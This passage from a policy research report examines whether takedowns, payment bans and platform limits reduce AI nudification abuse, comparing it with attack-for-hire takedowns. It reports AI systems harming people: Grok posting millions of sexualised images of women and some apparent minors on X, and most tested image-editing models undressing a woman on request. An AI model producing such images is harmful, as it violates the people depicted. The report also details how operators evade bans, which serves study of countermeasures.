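In 2014, attack-for-hire sites typically sent customers elsewhere to buy Bitcoin. Nudification sites can now offer a checkout that converts a card payment into cryptocurrency, and some customers may not realise they have bought any. More than 11 percent of customers would probably stay with a service that offered this, though nobody seems to have measured the actual share.

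A campaign against nudification payments would therefore have to include the companies that sell the cryptocurrency, which also need acquirers to accept cards. If it closed only the operators' own accounts, customers could still pay by card through those companies.

Nudification services may also be able to afford more replacement accounts than attack-for-hire sites could. Two of the attack-for-hire sites earned about $2,000 and $25,000 a month. Opening a dedicated card account for a risky business cost $25,000 to $50,000, so the sites had little choice but to use PayPal. The 18 nudification sites in Indicator's revenue estimate averaged between $24,000 and $170,000 a month, so some could pay for a new account with a few weeks' sales.

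### How long police action reduced attacks

Outsiders can count the harm done by attack-for-hire sites, which gives research on them a big advantage over research on nudification. Many attacks bounce traffic off badly configured computers belonging to other people. Researchers set up decoys that look like these computers and record whom the attackers target. Collier and colleagues compared five years of weekly attack counts from such records with the numbers expected from the season and the long-term trend. They found five large drops that coincided with action against the market.

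| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its section for attack-for-hire sites, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a teenager over vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, a large attack-for-hire site, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences a creator of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
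| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers first looked for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to events, so some drops could have other causes. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After police closed Webstresser, attacks on US targets fell, while attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled for four weeks. Dutch police had led the operation, and the researchers think customers were taking revenge.

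The longest fall came after the services lost a place to advertise, in a week when police seized no sites. That fall and the drop in cyberlocker visits after Britain's 2013 piracy block both suggest that removing the places where people find services can reduce how much those services are used.

Warning potential customers also seems to have helped. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for attack-for-hire services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped rising during those months, while attacks on American targets kept growing. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). British police could use similar advertisements to warn people who search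 for nudification tools about the new offence of creating fake intimate images.

### Fewer visits without a lasting fall in attacks

In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 attack-for-hire services, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the services returned, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 never did. In May 2023 authorities seized the domains of 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, half within 42 hours. Operators typically bought a domain that closely resembled the old one and announced it on Telegram.

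The attack-for-hire sites' replacement domains drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals had. But the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 percent after the first seizures, and it recovered within about six weeks. Part of that fall may have been a normal Christmas lull. The second round of seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

Customers could go elsewhere because two major services survived both rounds of seizures. Those two accounted for over half of the attacks that attack-for-hire sites reported on their own pages. New services also opened. If police seized the domains of half the leading nudification sites, visits to those sites could also collapse, but people could soon be making as many fake nudes as before. Researchers have no decoys that would reveal this recovery.

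Police redirected the seized domains to a page where the researchers could log every visit. The researchers compared these logs with estimates from SimilarWeb, the company behind many of the traffic estimates for nudification sites. SimilarWeb's figures were too low, but they rose and fell closely with the logged visits (a correlation of 0.81). This supports using SimilarWeb to follow a site's traffic over time, even if its totals are unreliable.

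### Kiwi Farms and the limits of acting together

The harassment forum Kiwi Farms lost access to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Google's advertising service in 2016, and hundreds of hosting companies refused it between 2014 and 2019. In 2022, several infrastructure companies, including Cloudflare, dropped the forum within weeks of each other. After Cloudflare withdrew, a company that screens out automated visitors did too. In October, several large carriers that connect the internet's networks, including Lumen and Zayo, intermittently refused to carry the forum's traffic.

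Kiwi Farms found other carriers and was stable again after its second recovery that month, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023). Companies at every level had acted against the site, but its operator needed only a few companies willing to replace them.

The payment bans had less revenue to cut off, since members can use a forum without buying anything. Members also had a community to return to, and many were presumably willing to search for it. A nudification customer can try another service, so an operator who is offline for a month may lose most of its customers for good. But this harms the operator more than it protects anyone, because those customers still get their pictures elsewhere.

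### Test purchases without funding the operators

An investigator could adapt the spam researchers' method to nudification without making a fake nude of a real person. They could see what a service does by running a free sample on a computer-generated picture, as in Indicator's audit, then buy credits to identify the service's bank and leave them unspent.

With a card issuer's help, investigators might be able to use nearly empty cards to identify operators' acquirers without paying the operators. When one of Levchenko and colleagues' orders failed because the card had too little money on it, the seller immediately tried two other banks, and the researchers could see which ones. Operators would probably learn to recognise such cards, as pharmacies learned to refuse cards from particular issuers, so investigators would need several issuers and might still have to make some real purchases.

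Researchers have limited what they paid these services. Levchenko and colleagues gave no affiliate programme more than $277, and bought only software they already had a licence for and medicines that needed no prescription. Karami and colleagues spent under $140 in total, and dropped plans to test one service when they learned it used hijacked home routers.

Paying a nudification service is harder to justify, because its main product harms the people in the photos. Buying $10 of credits from each of 50 sites every month would give the operators $6,000 a year, a tiny fraction of their revenue, but a university could reasonably refuse to pay them anything. Police would be better placed to run a programme of test purchases, since they already make them from attack-for-hire sites.

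Monthly purchases by investigators would probably be too infrequent to keep up with the busiest sites. Attack-for-hire sites were replacing their PayPal accounts every few days by the end of the 2014 study, and Bellingcat saw nudification payment options disappear within weeks. Investigators would also need cards and internet addresses from several countries, because operators offer different payment methods in different places. One pharmacy hid its Visa option from Americans after losing several accounts, but still showed it to visitors from Europe.

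## Where do users go when a service closes?

After the FBI seized attack-for-hire sites, their customers soon found other sites, and the number of attacks recovered within weeks. Someone whose nudification site closes can also try another site, or switch to a Telegram bot, a mainstream AI product such as Grok, or an open-weight model. All of these already have many users, but researchers know much less about how many users came because another service had closed.

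### Telegram bots

In 2024 WIRED identified at least 50 Telegram bots that claimed to make explicit pictures or videos of people. Together the bots displayed more than 4 million monthly users, according to *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, Jarvis's 2026 investigation for the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation. WIRED later found more than 1.4 million accounts signed up to 39 bots and channels, according to Indicator's *Misleading video turns Italy PM into unlikely anti-American icon*. The lower figure doesn't mean the audience shrank, because the first total counts a person once for every bot used in a month, while the second counts sign-ups and includes channels.

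The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least 36 bots in its March 2026 survey, and two public channels for sharing the images had about 74,000 members each. Digitalt Ansvar also found 36 bots in September, according to Martinsen's *Advarer mod nøgenbilleder på Telegram* (2026), though the two lists could contain entirely different bots.

Removing a bot disrupts a service less than closing a website does. WIRED's 2024 investigation found that Telegram seemed to remove these bots only after journalists reported them, and that new ones quickly took their place, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Many bots tell customers in advance what to do after a removal, and some link to a backup bot or a website. Jarvis found operators who number their bots, with some numbers in the mid-thirties. These numbers aren't a reliable count of removals, because an operator could skip numbers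 or open several bots at once.

The bot is often only the interface customers use. The operator may keep the code, the image generator and the record of customers' credits on other computers, so a replacement bot can accept credits bought through the old one, which gives paying customers a reason to switch to it.

Telegram says it removed nearly a million rule-breaking posts in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Millions use Telegram to create AI deepfake nudes as digital abuse escalates*. That figure doesn't show how many people lost access to a bot, or for how long.

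There is some evidence that bots keep serving people who can't reach a website. Jarvis found that many of the websites connected to the bots were blocked in Britain while the bots still worked there. A service that blocks British visitors to its site, as Itai Tech did after Ofcom's fine, may therefore still serve British customers.

None of these investigations followed users from one bot to the next. Some customers must drop out when a service moves, since the replacement domains of attack-for-hire sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals. A researcher could run a similar test on bots with Telegram's own counters, by recording a bot's monthly users every week and, after Telegram removed it, checking how many its successor had a month later. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

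### What happened when Grok made it easy

Grok provided a natural experiment, a sudden change that researchers did not arrange but can study. In late December 2025, users of X began replying to women's photos with requests for Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Users didn't have to find a service, open a new account or pay. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls X, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before Musk's post and over 4.4 million in the nine days after.

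The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each estimated how many of these images were sexual. The Times used AI models to classify 525,000 of them and checked a selection by hand. The center classified a random sample of 20,000, and its full figures are in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Estimate | What it counted | Share of images | Total |
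|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |

The second estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. Its total for children, about 23,000, comes from only 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) separately counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, or 160,000 in total, which fits the Times's average of 200,000 a day.

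On 9 January (the Times gives the 8th), X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. On 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half the images in a sample from the turn of the year showed people in minimal clothing, compared with under 10 percent on 13 and 14 January. Since the total also fell, the number of such images must have fallen more steeply than their share. Most of the decline seems to have come before the 14 January safeguards. X may have started filtering earlier, or the paywall may have deterred the users most likely to make these requests.

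People kept asking Grok to change women's clothes or appearance after it had apparently stopped complying. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for such requests and found over 428,000 posts between November and the end of March. Most dated from the weeks around New Year, but over 33,000 were from February and over 15,000 from March.

The number of these posts is a poor measure of how many images were made. By February most of the posts presumably produced no image. In January the search evidently missed most of the successful requests, because it found 428,000 posts in five months, while Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. A refused request can still do harm, because the woman may see a stranger publicly asking for her to be undressed.

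The surge in requests to Grok is strong evidence that many people will make nudified images when doing so is free and takes a one-sentence request. It is weaker evidence of how much ease alone matters, because Musk's post publicised the feature at the same time. Grok also offered an audience, which a private nudification site doesn't, and some users wanted to humiliate the woman pictured in front of other people. Requests more than halved between February and March, which fits with people giving up once Grok refused them.

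They may also have moved to another version of Grok. X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app, which made more explicit images than the version on X, including full nudity. In January the website didn't require a login, according to CIR's *Grok’d*. Because people use the website and app privately, outsiders can't tell how much of the activity that disappeared from X continued there. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding Grok images of people who appeared to be minors.

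Regulators were slower than X. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January and can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. Ofcom had not found a breach by the time it answered a later freedom of information request, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*. The European Commission also began investigating Grok's developer, xAI. The large fall in January therefore came before any penalty, although the threat of one may have made X act sooner.

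Other mainstream products are less useful substitutes. Ding and colleagues note that people have used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women from photos into bikinis. But both products refuse plain requests for nudity, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

### Open-weight models on other people's computers

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. Some nudification services run one for their customers, including sites Mantzarlis found that apparently use Qwen. Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing AI models, also hosts free demonstrations called Spaces, which let visitors try a model in their browser.

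In June 2026 AI Forensics examined how well these Spaces prevent abuse. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that only 3 percent of the popular Spaces audited had code that checked finished images, and none checked what users submitted. The audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter to Hugging Face published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The researchers also asked nine leading image-editing models to make a woman in an AI-generated picture topless, and seven did.

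Bouchaud and Semenzin opened image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted from such tools. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. Seventy-three percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those, or about six in ten of all requests, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in an uploaded picture. Almost all the people targeted were women, and 6.7 percent of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Few of the people targeted were recognisable public figures, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were real people.

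The researchers call 73 percent a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. The figure could also be too high. They kept no record of who sent each request, so someone who got an error message and reworded the request ten times could count as ten requests. People with ordinary photos to edit also have many other tools, while people with sexual requests may have come to Hugging Face because those tools refused them.

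Hugging Face runs the Spaces on its own computers, so it can close them or require filters, and its rules already forbid sexual content made without consent. A filter that blocked all nudity would also stop lawful uses. Bouchaud and Faddoul argue in a follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, that a test should also check whether the person in the finished picture is still recognisable as the person in the upload.

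### Open-weight models at home

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable models that imitate particular real people. Most are small add-ons that let a general image model reproduce one person's face or body. The figure counts available models, so it is little help in estimating how many people used them to make sexual images.

The clearest example of displacement is the transfer of AI models from Civitai to Hugging Face. After Civitai lost its card processing and banned models of real people, users uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models that a reporter sent it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. But a few volunteers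 can move thousands of files, so the uploads don't show that Civitai's users moved too. Comparing downloads of the same models on the two sites would provide better evidence.

Payment and advertising measures can't affect someone who runs a model at home. He buys nothing from a nudification service, so there is no merchant account for an acquirer to close. He doesn't need an advertisement to find the tool again, and the model would keep working even if every nudification website went offline. Model-hosting sites can still make the files harder to find, and courts can still punish him if police find out.

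Running a model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience, which probably rules it out for most people who now pay a website. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that people typically use models on someone else's computers. But people who don't run a model themselves may be able to ask someone who does, and one skilled person can make pictures for many others. 4chan users call the people who fulfil requests for fake nudes "wizards", and some wizards do it for praise rather than money, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

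### Does displacement defeat intervention?

On the pessimistic view, closing one service just sends its users to the next. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* argues that new tools can appear as quickly as old ones disappear, and Ding and colleagues compare current efforts to whack-a-mole. Displacement could even make things worse, because a regular customer who learns to run a model at home no longer pays for each image and leaves no payment records for police to find.

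The numbered bots and re-uploaded models support the pessimists' claim about supply, but a replacement tool doesn't necessarily get its predecessor's users. Ding and colleagues want measures that cover more of the supply chain at once, and don't conclude that intervention is hopeless.

Optimists think most users are casual, so a little more effort, cost or risk will stop many of them. CIR argues that even basic safeguards can greatly reduce abuse, and that a paywall makes casual abuse harder because paying users are easier to identify. The fall in images on X supports the optimists' view, as does the low share of vDOS customers who switched to Bitcoin when PayPal payments stopped. But nobody has shown what share of users are casual, and CIR found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse in one hour of requests to Grok.

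Both views could be right about different users. Suppose a service has 900 casual customers who each make two images of one person, and 100 regulars who each make a total of 40 images of five people. When it closes, 80 percent of the casual customers give up and all the regulars go elsewhere. The number of users falls by 72 percent, but the number of images falls by only 25 percent, which the pessimists could cite. If every customer targets different people, the number of victims falls by 51 percent, which the optimists could cite.

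### What data on abandoned attempts would show

To settle the argument, researchers would need to follow people who tried to make an image and failed, and record whether they tried again, how many other services they used, and whether they had an image a day, a week or a month later. They would also need a comparison group, because many people give up even when nothing stops them. For example, if 30 of every 100 people who reach a working service end up with an image, and 12 of every 100 who find it closed get one somewhere else, then the closure prevented 18 of the 30, or 60 percent, and displacement accounts for the other 12.

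AI Forensics came close to collecting this data. Its Spaces turned away everyone who submitted a request that week, but it deliberately stored nothing that could identify them, so it can't say who tried again. Giving each visitor a random code that expired after a few days would have shown how many returned to the same Spaces, but not whether they went to another site. The browsing panels that economists used to study piracy could show moves between sites if enough panel members visited nudification sites. They would still miss most activity inside Telegram and everything run locally on a home computer.

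X and xAI probably have the best records, because the same business runs Grok on X and Grok's own website and app. The company could count how many of the accounts that Grok refused in January soon made similar requests on the website or app. It could match only people who had logged in, so the count would be a minimum. Ofcom could ask for these figures in its investigation and publish only the totals.
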